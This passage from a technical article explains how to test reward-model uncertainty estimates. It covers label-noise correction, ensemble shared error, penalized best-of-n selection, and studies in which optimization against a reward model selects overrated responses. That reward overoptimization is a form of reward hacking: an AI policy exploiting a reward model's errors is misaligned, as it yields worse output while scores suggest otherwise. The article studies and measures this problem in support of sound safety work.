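The method can't recover the true gap of any one response, but it can correct averages, and the plot of gap size by uncertainty group uses only averages. In the invented test from the previous section, the mean squared gap rose from 0.49 in the least uncertain group to 1.44 in the most uncertain, a ratio of 2.9. If noise in the gold reward contributed 0.25 to each figure, the true values would be 0.24 and 1.19, a ratio of about 5, and the uncertainty score would be considerably more informative than it seemed.

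Independence is hard to achieve. Afrin and Shihab had two reward models from different families, one built on Llama-3-8B and the other on Mistral-7B, score responses from a small language model. The Spearman correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

If each score were true quality plus independent noise, the two would correlate positively, because both would contain the same quality. The correlation of −0.21 suggests that, on open-ended prompts, at least one score wasn't measuring quality in the way the correction assumes. A positive correlation wouldn't prove independence either, since shared errors would also raise it. The researchers also note that models from different families don't necessarily have independent errors, and they confirmed the correction only in simulation.

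When the assumption fails, an error shared by only the two references stays in the estimate and makes the gap look too large. If the reward model shares the error too, the error tends to cancel out of the measured gaps and make them look too small, which is more dangerous. Afrin and Shihab suggest using references that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. That is good advice for mathematics and code, but open-ended prompts have no exact checker.

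### Correcting for label errors

The tester should first estimate the flip rate by relabeling a random subset more carefully than before, for instance by using experts, allowing more time and collecting several opinions per pair. The relabelers should not see the old label or the reward model's prediction. If they reverse 20 of 200 labels, the estimated flip rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 15%. Sampling from every confidence level also shows whether flips are more common on uncertain pairs.

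The recorded data give a rough check on this estimate. Random flips make every group's recorded error rate at least f, so in the running example f can't be much above 20%, the recorded error rate at confidence 0.95. Menon and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, a tester can estimate the noise rates from the range of recorded probabilities, without relabeling. This works best if the reward model is almost never wrong in some identifiable group, which a tester can't simply assume.

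The next step is to reverse the formulas:

true error rate = (recorded error rate − f) / (1 − 2f)

true AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (1 − a − b)

The first formula also corrects selective risk and the accuracy of each group in the ECE calculation. If the flip rate differs between confidence levels, each group needs its own f, and the simple AUROC correction no longer applies. The tester can instead recompute AUROC from the corrected counts of wrong and correct verdicts. Corrections magnify sampling noise. In the running example, dividing by 0.75 increases the standard error of AUROC by a third.

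Taking a majority vote of several judges per pair can reduce the flip rate itself. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the running example's AUROC would measure 0.645 instead of 0.618. Ielanskyi and colleagues instead recommend computing AUROC separately with each judge's labels and averaging the results. This makes the result more stable but doesn't reduce the pull toward 0.5, so three such judges would still give 0.618 on average.

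In their experiments, the standard deviation of AUROC reached 0.04 with one judge. Using four judges halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. But the halving follows from the procedure. They drew results at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool of judge runs, so the standard deviation had to fall with the square root of the number drawn, even if every judge shared the same bias.

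Relabeling the pairs where a confident reward model disagrees with the label finds mistakes efficiently. In the running example, about 17 or 18 of the 40 recorded errors at confidence 0.95 are bad labels, compared with one in ten of all labels. But relabeling only those pairs can only reduce the model's recorded errors. It would miss the two or three pairs at this confidence where the model is wrong and a flipped label matches its verdict.

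Selective relabeling can even make uninformative uncertainty estimates look informative. Suppose a reward model is wrong on 30% of pairs at every confidence level, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If 10% of the reference labels are flipped, every confidence group has a recorded error rate of 34%. If the tester then relabels the pairs where the model and the label disagree in the two most confident groups, the recorded error rate in those groups falls to 27%, and AUROC rises to 0.54. The tester can prevent this by also relabeling a random sample of the agreements and of the less confident pairs, and weighting each relabeled pair by the number of pairs it represents.

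The tester should report results for a range of flip rates. The table shows the running example's recorded results corrected using the estimated flip rate of 10% and both ends of its confidence interval.

| Measure | Recorded | Corrected for 7% flips | Corrected for 10% flips | Corrected for 15% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 34.0% | 31.4% | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| ECE | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.024 |
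| Selective risk at 20% coverage | 20.0% | 15.1% | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| AUROC | 0.618 | 0.643 | 0.657 | 0.691 |

AUROC is modest at every flip rate in the table, but the finding that the reward model is overconfident is less certain. At a 15% flip rate, the corrected ECE of 0.024 is about what a perfectly calibrated reward model would get by chance on 1,000 pairs.

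## Measuring error on the responses that optimization selects

The 1,000 pairs in the running example, like those in most test sets, contain ordinary responses from a policy that has not been optimized against the reward model. Optimization favors responses with high scores, and a score may be high because the response is good or because the reward model overrates it. The responses that best-of-n sampling keeps are therefore overrated more often, and by more, than randomly sampled ones.

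A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and the reward model's error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| n | Share of selected responses that are overrated | Mean signed gap | Root mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.25 | 1.49 |
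| 64 | 98% | 1.66 | 1.83 |

The share of overrated responses is n/(n + 1). If the reward model assigns an uncertainty of 1 to every response, that uncertainty is exactly right for random responses, but at n = 64 the typical gap is almost twice as large.

An overestimate of this kind does little harm by itself. True quality rises as much as the error does, and halving every score would remove the average overestimate without changing which responses best-of-n selects. Harm comes when errors are larger for some responses than for others. Suppose 32 of 64 candidates are ordinary, with a true quality of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 32 are odd, with a true quality of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. The reward model ranks an ordinary response above an odd one 69% of the time. But best-of-64 selects an odd response about 99% of the time, because only odd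 responses get very high scores, and the result is worse on average than choosing at random. If the uncertainty estimates are accurate, subtracting twice the standard deviation from each score cuts the share of odd selections to about 18%.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for normally distributed errors whose spread depends on true quality. As n grows, the true quality of the selected response approaches the level at which the spread is largest. If that level is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than random choice. In one of their simulations where large n did harm, the reward model still had a rank accuracy of 0.828.

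### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, while most tests pool responses across many prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each. The judge, GPT-5, scored each response from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response with the highest judge score achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

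Most of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Ties made selection worse, since the judge used only about 20 different scores and scored the candidates equally in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two candidates per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the improvement captured from 21% to 61%.

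The same problem affects uncertainty scores. Suppose a score is high for every response to a hard prompt and low for every response to an easy one. It may correlate well with the reward gap across prompts, but a penalty based on it lowers the reward of every candidate for a prompt by the same amount, so it never changes which one is selected. A tester should therefore compute the correlation within each prompt and average the results.

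### Running the test

One pool of responses is enough to test many values of n:

1. Draw K responses to each test prompt from the policy, where K is at least the largest n of interest.
2. Record each response's score, uncertainty and gold reward, and put the scores and gold rewards on a common scale. Centre them on the mean of the whole pool, since centring on the selected responses would hide the overestimate.
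3. For each n, compute the probability that best-of-n would select each response.
4. Use these probabilities as weights to recompute the mean signed gap, the root mean squared gap, the mean uncertainty and the share of gaps that exceed the stated uncertainty.

If j is a response's rank by score, counting up from the lowest, the probability in step 3 is

P(selected) = C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula, which Gui and colleagues use, follows from the fact that the other n − 1 draws must all come from the j − 1 responses with lower scores. The next table applies it to the four responses from the previous sections, whose uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the absolute gap.

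| n | Mean reward-model score | Mean gold reward | Mean signed gap | Mean uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.60 |

The gold reward peaks at n = 2 and then falls back to its starting value, a small example of overoptimization. The gap grows from 0.33 to 1.50 while the uncertainty declines slightly, despite the high correlation over the whole pool.

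For large n, the highest-scoring responses get nearly all the weight. At n = 64, about 47% of selections come from the top 1% of scores and 99% from the top 7%. A random test set of 1,000 responses would contain only about ten from that top 1%. A tester with a limited labeling budget can label the top-scoring responses to each prompt, plus a small random sample of the rest to estimate the mean.

The pool can't show what happens when n exceeds K. Faults confined to the top 0.1% of a reward model's scores can change the average result of best-of-32 by at most 3% of the reward's range, but for best-of-2,000 the limit is 86%.

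To recompute AUROC or calibration error, a tester needs pairs of responses, which can be made by matching each selected response with a random candidate for the same prompt. The reward model's error rate on these pairs will differ from its rate on the original test, so part of any change in AUROC may come from the new mix of pairs.

Reinforcement learning requires a separate test because it can move a policy much further than best-of-n does. A common measure of this distance is the KL divergence from the initial policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* quotes an upper bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. The bound is 3.2 for 64 samples per prompt and only 8.4 for 12,500, while a reinforcement learning run can exceed 50. The tester should save checkpoints during training, sample new responses to the same held-out prompts from each one, label them, and plot the measures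 against the KL divergence. These samples need no further selection, because training has already shifted the policy toward responses that score highly.

### How often selection fails

Gui and colleagues applied their method to 13 reward models on five tasks from PPE, with 32 responses per prompt and exact checks of correctness. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, responses in the top eighth by score were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With three of the reward models, best-of-n did worse than a single random response at every n above 1, and at n = 32 it solved 8 to 17 percentage points fewer problems. A fourth, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and lost 6 points by n = 32.

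They then tested which statistics, computed on half of each dataset, predicted where a lower limit on n would help on the other half. The excess of correct answers in the top eighth had an AUROC of 0.983, and ordinary rank accuracy had 0.972. The difference was well within the margin of error, since a limit clearly helped in only nine of 130 cases. Accuracy on ordinary responses is thus a better guide to selection than one might expect from the theory, at least up to n = 32. A third statistic, the spread of the top scores, required no correctness labels but had an AUROC of only 0.355.

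### Errors that ensemble members share

An ensemble's disagreement also requires no labels. In their covariance analysis, Afrin and Shihab show which part of the error it leaves out. Suppose an ensemble has J members, each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Each error is then the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the scores divides the variance of the individual part by J but leaves the shared part intact:

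variance of the mean's error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

Disagreement is the variance of the members' scores around their mean. The shared part moves all the scores together, so it cancels:

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With four members, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the mean's error has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. Averaging 1.6 independent members would do as well, since 1/1.6 = 0.625. The expected disagreement is 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375. (Dividing by J − 1 instead of J, as a sample variance does, would give 0.5.)

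Four members with independent errors, each with a variance of 0.5, also have an expected disagreement of 0.375, but their mean's error has a variance of only 0.125. The two ensembles look equally uncertain, but the error variance of one ensemble's mean is five times that of the other.

Statistics computed from an ensemble's scores alone can't measure the error its members share. Suppose four members score a response 3, 4, 4 and 5. Their errors are −1, 0, 0 and 1 if its true quality is 4, but 1, 2, 2 and 3 if its true quality is 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic computed only from them is the same too. Afrin and Shihab prove this for errors that vary from response to response, the kind best-of-n can exploit. Measuring shared error requires outside evidence or an assumption about its structure.

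Shared error also limits how much protection an ensemble can offer against selection. Let v be the variance of the mean's error, and assume that the error's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that variance. For any positive number t, the expected value of e^(t × error) is then at most e^(t²v/2). The exponential of the largest of n errors can't exceed the sum of all n exponentials, so

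expected largest error ≤ (ln n)/t + tv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n / v), which gives

expected overstatement of the selected response ≤ √(2v ln n)

For the four-member ensemble at n = 32, the bound is √(2 × 0.625 × 3.47), or about 2.08. With infinitely many members it would still be 1.86, because v can't fall below 0.5. The actual overstatement can be well below the bound. If true quality and the errors are normally distributed and true quality has a variance of 1, the four-member ensemble's average overstatement is about 1.0.

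The correlation of 0.5 in this example is realistic. Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble of four reward models from three families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent members. They measured the members' errors against another reward model, whose noise may have made those errors seem more correlated than they were.

### An audit on GSM8K

Afrin and Shihab also tested five small reward models on GSM8K, where a program can check the answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 candidates for each of 320 problems. The researchers used 120 problems to fit the selection rules, 80 to estimate error and 120 for the final test. The next table shows results for five ways of selecting from the 32 candidates.

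| Selection rule | Problems solved, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Lowest of five scores | 13 |
| Mean minus a multiple of disagreement | 13 |
| Mean weighted by error covariance | 13 |
| Perfect selection | 44 |

Selecting with the disagreement penalty solved one more problem than selecting with the plain mean, which is no evidence of a benefit. Across all possible ensembles, using five members instead of one raised the share of problems solved by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Only 3% of the candidates were correct, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect, and the results may not apply to stronger language models.

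The researchers also computed a certificate, an upper limit on how much quality selection could lose. They took two candidates for each of the 80 problems and estimated the error variance using two references, the exact answer check and a separate reward model. The median estimate was 0.017, but the certificate also had to allow for sampling error, which added about 0.61 with 80 pairs. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, selection rule and n, the certificate was valid but uninformative, because its limit was 1 and loss is measured from 0 to 1. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

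### A guarantee for penalized selection

A penalty on uncertainty does come with a guarantee under one strong condition. Let s be a response's score, r its true reward and u its uncertainty, and suppose that r lies within u of s for every candidate. Let A be the candidate with the highest s − u, and B the candidate with the highest true reward. Then

r(A) ≥ s(A) − u(A), because A's true reward is within u(A) of its score

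s(A) − u(A) ≥ s(B) − u(B), because A has the highest s − u

s(B) − u(B) ≥ r(B) − 2u(B), because B's score is within u(B) of its true reward

Together, these give r(A) ≥ r(B) − 2u(B). Penalized selection therefore loses at most twice the uncertainty of the best candidate, however uncertain the other candidates are. Choosing the highest score without a penalty can lose up to u(B) plus the selected response's uncertainty, and it favors responses with large uncertainty. The proof still works if the reward model adds the same constant to every score for a prompt.

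The condition is that the bounds cover all candidates at once, because the proof uses the bounds of only two candidates and nobody knows in advance which two. If each bound holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 64 bounds for a prompt hold together only 4% of the time. For all of them to hold 95% of the time, each must hold 99.9% of the time. If the errors are normal, that requires widening the bounds from about 2.0 to 3.4 standard deviations, and heavier tails would require more.

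AUROC and rank correlation don't test this condition, because both depend only on the order of the uncertainty scores. Dividing every u by 100 leaves both metrics unchanged but makes almost every bound fail. EBCE depends on the size of the bounds, but it averages over a fixed test set.

A tester can check the bounds directly by computing the largest ratio of absolute gap to u among the n candidates for each prompt. The bounds cover every candidate for a prompt if this ratio is at most 1. If the bounds are too narrow, the tester can widen them by multiplying u by the 95th percentile of the largest ratios on a set of calibration prompts. The new bounds should cover all candidates on about 95% of future prompts, as long as the policy, the kind of prompt and n stay the same.

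In the four-response example, the ratios are 0, 1.25, 1.11 and 2.5, so every u must be multiplied by 2.5. The best response's uncertainty becomes 2.25, and the guaranteed limit on the loss is 4.5. The actual loss is 1, because penalized selection still chooses response 4. Bounds this wide satisfy the condition but offer no useful protection, so a tester should report their width as well as their coverage.

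A penalty also needs uncertainty that differs between candidates, since subtracting the same u from every score doesn't change their ranking. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ran policy simulations in which the error variances were known exactly. Taking those variances into account cut the variance of the policy's true reward by a factor of 16 when they ranged from 3 to 100, but by a factor of only 1.5 when they ranged from 3 to 10. Part of the reduction may come just from staying near the initial policy, because their method also kept the variance-aware policy at least as close to it as the policy that ignored variance.

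### The scale of the penalty

Suppose candidate A has a score of 5 and u = 2, and candidate B has a score of 4 and u = 1.5.

| Candidate | Score | u | Score − u | Score − u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

Subtracting the uncertainty score u from the reward selects response A, while subtracting u² selects response B. Squaring doesn't change the order of the uncertainty scores, so u and u² have the same AUROC and rank correlation.

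Published methods differ in this way. Zhai and colleagues subtract a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation, while *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a multiple of its variance. The effect of a variance penalty also depends on the units of the reward. If all the scores and standard deviations in the table were ten times smaller, the variances would be a hundred times smaller, and subtracting u² would select A. A penalty multiplier chosen for one reward model may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another.

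Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five small reward models on labels from a larger gold reward model, with 25% of the labels flipped. In best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, selecting responses by the ensemble's mean reward led to overoptimization, but subtracting half the variance from the mean prevented it. In reinforcement learning, the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. The five members started from the same pretrained model and used the same data, so they probably shared many errors, but their disagreement evidently captured enough of the remaining error to be useful in this set-up. Eisenstein and colleagues used more varied ensembles and still found failures that every member shared.

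### Uncertainty during training

In 2024, Zhai and colleagues tracked uncertainty over training runs using two ensembles of low-rank adapters, one ordinary and one with an extra training term that pushes the adapters apart. They trained a policy on the mean reward of each ensemble, without an uncertainty penalty. With the ordinary ensemble, uncertainty rose quickly as the KL divergence went from 0 to 50, which made it hard to distinguish good policies from the overoptimized ones at divergences of about 50 to 100. Uncertainty rose more gradually with the diverse ensemble.

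A gradual rise is useful for monitoring a run, but it doesn't show that uncertainty tracks error among responses to the same prompt. The training-run evidence from Zhang, Ton and colleagues doesn't show this either. Computing the within-prompt correlation between uncertainty and error at each checkpoint would test it.

In Zhai and colleagues' summarization experiment, the penalty kept uncertainty within a limited range over four training runs, and the gold reward no longer fell late in training. The reward model's own score ended lower than without the penalty. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the penalty also discouraged good but unfamiliar responses.

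### Prediction error as a penalty

A more recent method needs only one reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary responses from the policy. The squared prediction error is the uncertainty score, since the second network should predict poorly on unfamiliar responses. The method, called caution, puts the reward and the prediction error on a common scale and subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward.

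They trained the second network only on responses to GSM8K problems, then ran best-of-n up to n = 512 on GSM8K and two harder sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. Each cell in the table lists the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
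|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points at n = 512 and removed most of the decline. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% gain, but that figure is relative and appears to compare peak accuracy with the penalty to accuracy without it at n = 512. They also say that accuracy with the penalty kept rising as n increased, but it ended 1.5 points below its peak.

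In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% when the penalty had a weight of 0.2 and the reward 0.8, and 81.0% with the weights reversed. Predicting the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal state gave at most 74.9%. Second networks that made better predictions did slightly worse at selection, perhaps because they also predicted unfamiliar responses well.

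The last row of the table shows selection by penalty alone, which ignores the reward and takes the most predictable response. It beat the reward model on all three sets and the combination on the two harder ones, so prediction error must carry information about quality. One of the paper's examples suggests how. Among 1,000 responses, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that didn't follow the required format, and the penalty moved that answer to 996th place. As with Bukharin and colleagues' correlations, a link with quality doesn't show that prediction error tracks the reward model's error. A tester could check this by looking only at wrong answers, which all have the same gold reward, and seeing whether prediction error is higher for those that the reward model scores highly.

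## Which measure to use for which purpose

An uncertainty score that works well for deciding when to withhold a verdict may be useless as a penalty in training, so a tester should decide what the score is for before choosing a measure. The table covers five common uses.

| Use | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding verdicts or sending them to a stronger judge | Selective risk at the planned coverage | It counts every error equally, however costly |
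| Raising an alarm about likely errors | Precision and recall at the error rate expected in use | An average over all errors can hide a kind that the alarm never catches |
| Penalizing uncertain rewards in best-of-n or reinforcement learning | Within prompts, how often the bounds cover every candidate and how wide they are, plus the signed gap on selected responses | The results go out of date as the policy changes |
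| Choosing which pairs to label next | Correlation between epistemic uncertainty and the error that more labels would remove | The pairs with the most removable error may not teach the reward model the most |
| Reporting probabilities to a user | ECE together with the Brier score or log loss | Opposite errors on different kinds of prompt can cancel |

### Routing and alarms

Selective risk is the natural measure for withholding because it is the error rate that users will see. Routing is less simple. Asking a stronger judge helps only if the first choice was wrong, and how much it helps depends on how bad that choice was:

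expected gain = probability of a wrong choice × average loss when the choice is wrong

Landesberg tested three uncertainty scores for routing on 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena. A language-model judge chose among four responses, and the gain was the difference in reference score between the best response and the chosen one. The margin between the judge's top two scores had a correlation of 0.01 with the gain. The other two uncertainty scores, the width of a 95% confidence interval requested from the judge and the standard deviation of five repeated judge scores, each reached 0.26.

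When the best response could be looked up for a quarter of the prompts, routing by interval width achieved 26% of perfect routing's improvement over random routing, and routing by margin achieved 5%.

Interval width was a poor error detector. Its correlation with whether the choice was wrong was only 0.08, but among wrong choices, its correlation with the size of the loss was 0.34. Across five groups of prompts, a larger standard deviation of repeated scores went with slightly fewer errors but much larger losses per error. A tester who looked only at AUROC would probably have discarded both uncertainty scores.

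When some errors are much worse than others, selective risk should use the average loss instead of the error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports a similar measure. It compares the reward model's average error on the half of the responses where the model is most confident with its average error on a random half.

Costs also determine where to set an alarm. If a review costs $1 and always catches the error, and a missed error costs $3, reviewing a group of verdicts pays when more than a third of them are wrong. In the running example, this is true at confidence 0.55 and 0.65, where 45% and 40% are wrong, but not at 0.75, where 30% are. The tester should therefore look at the precision of the last group added, not of all flags together. Flagging every verdict with confidence 0.75 or below gives an overall precision of 38.3%, which is above a third, but the last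 200 reviews cost $200 and prevent only $180 of losses. If only 5% of verdicts were wrong, with the same recall and false-flag rate, even the least confident group would have a precision of 9.1%, and reviewing any group would lose money.

Precision and recall also average over kinds of error. *CriticHack* (2026) gives an example from robotics, using the AUROC of a reward model's scores rather than of its uncertainty. Over 20,992 attempts at a task, a success outscored a failure 81% of the time. The figure was 96% against most failures, but only 37% against the 3,636 that involved the wrong object. The reward model already had this fault on the initial policy's attempts, so a test that separated the kinds of failure could have found it before training.

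### Penalties, labels and stated probabilities

An uncertainty penalty is useful only if it changes the selected response to a better one. The table lists coverage rather than AUROC because the guarantee for penalized selection requires bounds that cover every candidate for a prompt. It also lists the signed gap because an ensemble's disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all its members share.

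A tester with gold rewards can also measure the result of selection directly. Landesberg calls this measure recovery:

recovery = (gold reward of the selected response − average gold reward) / (best gold reward − average gold reward)

Recovery is 0% for a random choice and 100% for a perfect one. Over many prompts, the tester averages the numerator and the denominator separately. In the four-response example, best-of-4 selects a response of average quality, so recovery is 0%. A penalty large enough to change the choice selects the worst response, so recovery falls to −100%. Comparing recovery with and without the penalty on the same candidates shows whether the penalty helps at that n.

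When uncertainty is used to choose which pairs to label, it should be tested on whether it predicts the error that more labels would remove, because labels can't remove all error. If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, the expected log loss can't fall below 0.673, and a reward model that gives a probability of 0.6 already achieves that. Ranking pairs by low confidence would put this one near the top of the list, even though another label wouldn't improve the model's prediction for it. To test this, a tester can train on half of the labels, record the uncertainty and log loss on held-out pairs, train again on all the labels, and check whether loss fell most where uncertainty had been high. Single labels are noisy, so the comparison should be between groups of pairs.

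An uncertainty score that tracks error well may still be a poor way to choose which pairs to label, because a label is valuable mainly for what the model learns from it about other pairs. Active learning failed in Gleave and Irving's experiments even though uncertainty was somewhat correlated with error. The final test has to compare the score with random selection at the same labeling budget.

If people will act on the probabilities, ECE is the right measure to start with, but it should be paired with one that rewards discrimination. Landesberg compared two ways of getting a probability from a judge on 490 pairs. Asking for it directly gave an average calibration error of 0.12 over five equally weighted bins, compared with 0.27 for the probability the model assigned to its one-word answer. Yet response A won 53% of the time when the stated probability averaged 0.43, and only 46% of the time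 when it averaged 0.69. This reversal may be chance with so few pairs, but a user would want to know about it, and the average error doesn't reveal it.

### Within-prompt correlation and best-of-n

Developers ultimately care about results after optimization. Most of the evidence on whether test-set measures predict those results is about the reward or judge score rather than its uncertainty.

In Landesberg's main test, on 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but recovery was only 21%. Three of the four responses to each prompt came from the same language model, one of them with different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger model, so the responses were often close in quality. GPT-5's top choice was the best response on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

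The variance shares from this test show where the overall correlation came from:

overall correlation = b√(B₁B₂) + w√((1 − B₁)(1 − B₂))

Here b is the correlation between prompt averages, w is the correlation within prompts, and B₁ and B₂ are the shares of variance in the judge's scores and the reference scores that lie between prompts. With w = 0.27 and shares of 74% and 81%, the second term is 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), so only 0.06 of the 0.47 came from telling apart responses to the same prompt.

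The within-prompt correlation, w, is much closer to recovery. If scores and quality are normally distributed, a response whose score is two standard deviations above its prompt's average has an expected quality 2w standard deviations above average. Selecting the top score then achieves a fraction w of the best possible gain, which predicts a recovery of 27%. Actual recovery was lower, and ties probably account for much of the difference, since at least two responses shared the top score on nearly every prompt.

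Landesberg also tested five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation overestimates recovery, but it ranks the five judges correctly, while the within-prompt correlation swaps the second and third. The overall correlation may therefore be adequate for comparing judges on one test set, but it fails badly across test sets. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 without making it any better at choosing among the original four. In a pilot with 24 prompts and four samples from one policy, which is how developers usually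 run best-of-n, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 2.2%.

Recalibrating the scores with an order-preserving function raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across the five judges but barely changed recovery.

Asking judges to compare responses directly had mixed results. In the separate best-of-2 test, it raised recovery to 61%, mainly by cutting ties from 60% to 4%, although 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad response. But when judges compared every pair among four candidates, recovery fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Recovery figures from different set-ups shouldn't be compared, because GPT-5's 80% is far above the 21% in the main test.

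The same formula applies to an uncertainty score and the absolute reward gap. Suppose differences between prompts account for 80% of the variance in uncertainty and 60% of the variance in the gap, and the prompt averages have a correlation of 0.7. Even with no correlation within prompts, the overall correlation would be 0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.6), or 0.48, which is higher than any correlation Gleave and Irving measured.

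### Accuracy and results after optimization

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy and other measures predict the quality of an optimized policy. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, each with a different share of the labels flipped. They used each model as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 combinations. They optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against every reward model, using best-of-1,280 sampling and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

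The outcome was the gain in gold reward from optimizing the tested reward model, divided by the gain from optimizing the gold reward itself. For example, gains of 1.2 and 2 give an outcome of 0.6. The next table lists the Spearman correlation of several test-set measures with this outcome.

| Measure on the test set | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
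| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation with the gold reward within prompts | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Recovery in best-of-5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ECE | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Accuracy did about as well as measures that look much closer to the real task, including recovery, while ECE predicted almost nothing. ECE here was computed from score margins, so the result doesn't directly test ensembles or other epistemic estimates. The result is unsurprising for best-of-n, which ignores the scale of the scores. It is more interesting for PPO, because *SWE-RM* argues that a high ECE biases the training updates and makes them less stable. Wen and colleagues found no sign that this affected final quality, though their reward models differed only in label noise.

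These correlations are also less certain than they appear in the table. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they aren't independent. Without a KL divergence penalty, the correlation between accuracy and the PPO outcome was 0.61 in the main experiment and 0.48 in a later one that apparently used the same reward models.

Wen and colleagues also work out what accuracy should predict in the simplest case, where the reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Their equations reduce to

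share of the reward gain that is real = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

An accuracy of 75% means that half of the apparent gain is real. At the running example's accuracy of 70%, about 35% is real. The reward models tested did not all follow this curve. At similar levels of accuracy, optimization caused almost no decline in true quality with one gold reward, but a noticeable decline for nearly every reward model with another. The noise in real reward models depends on the response, and accuracy doesn't measure that dependence.

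Their results also complicate the advice to test on responses from the policy being optimized. Testing this way slightly raised the correlation between accuracy and outcome for PPO but lowered it for best-of-n. The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared top-ranked responses with middling ones, and best-of-n results when it compared middling responses with poor ones. PPO moves the policy further than best-of-n does, so it makes sense that errors among top-ranked responses matter more for PPO.

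Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with publicly available and newly trained reward models. Across 113 of them, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven benchmarks. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

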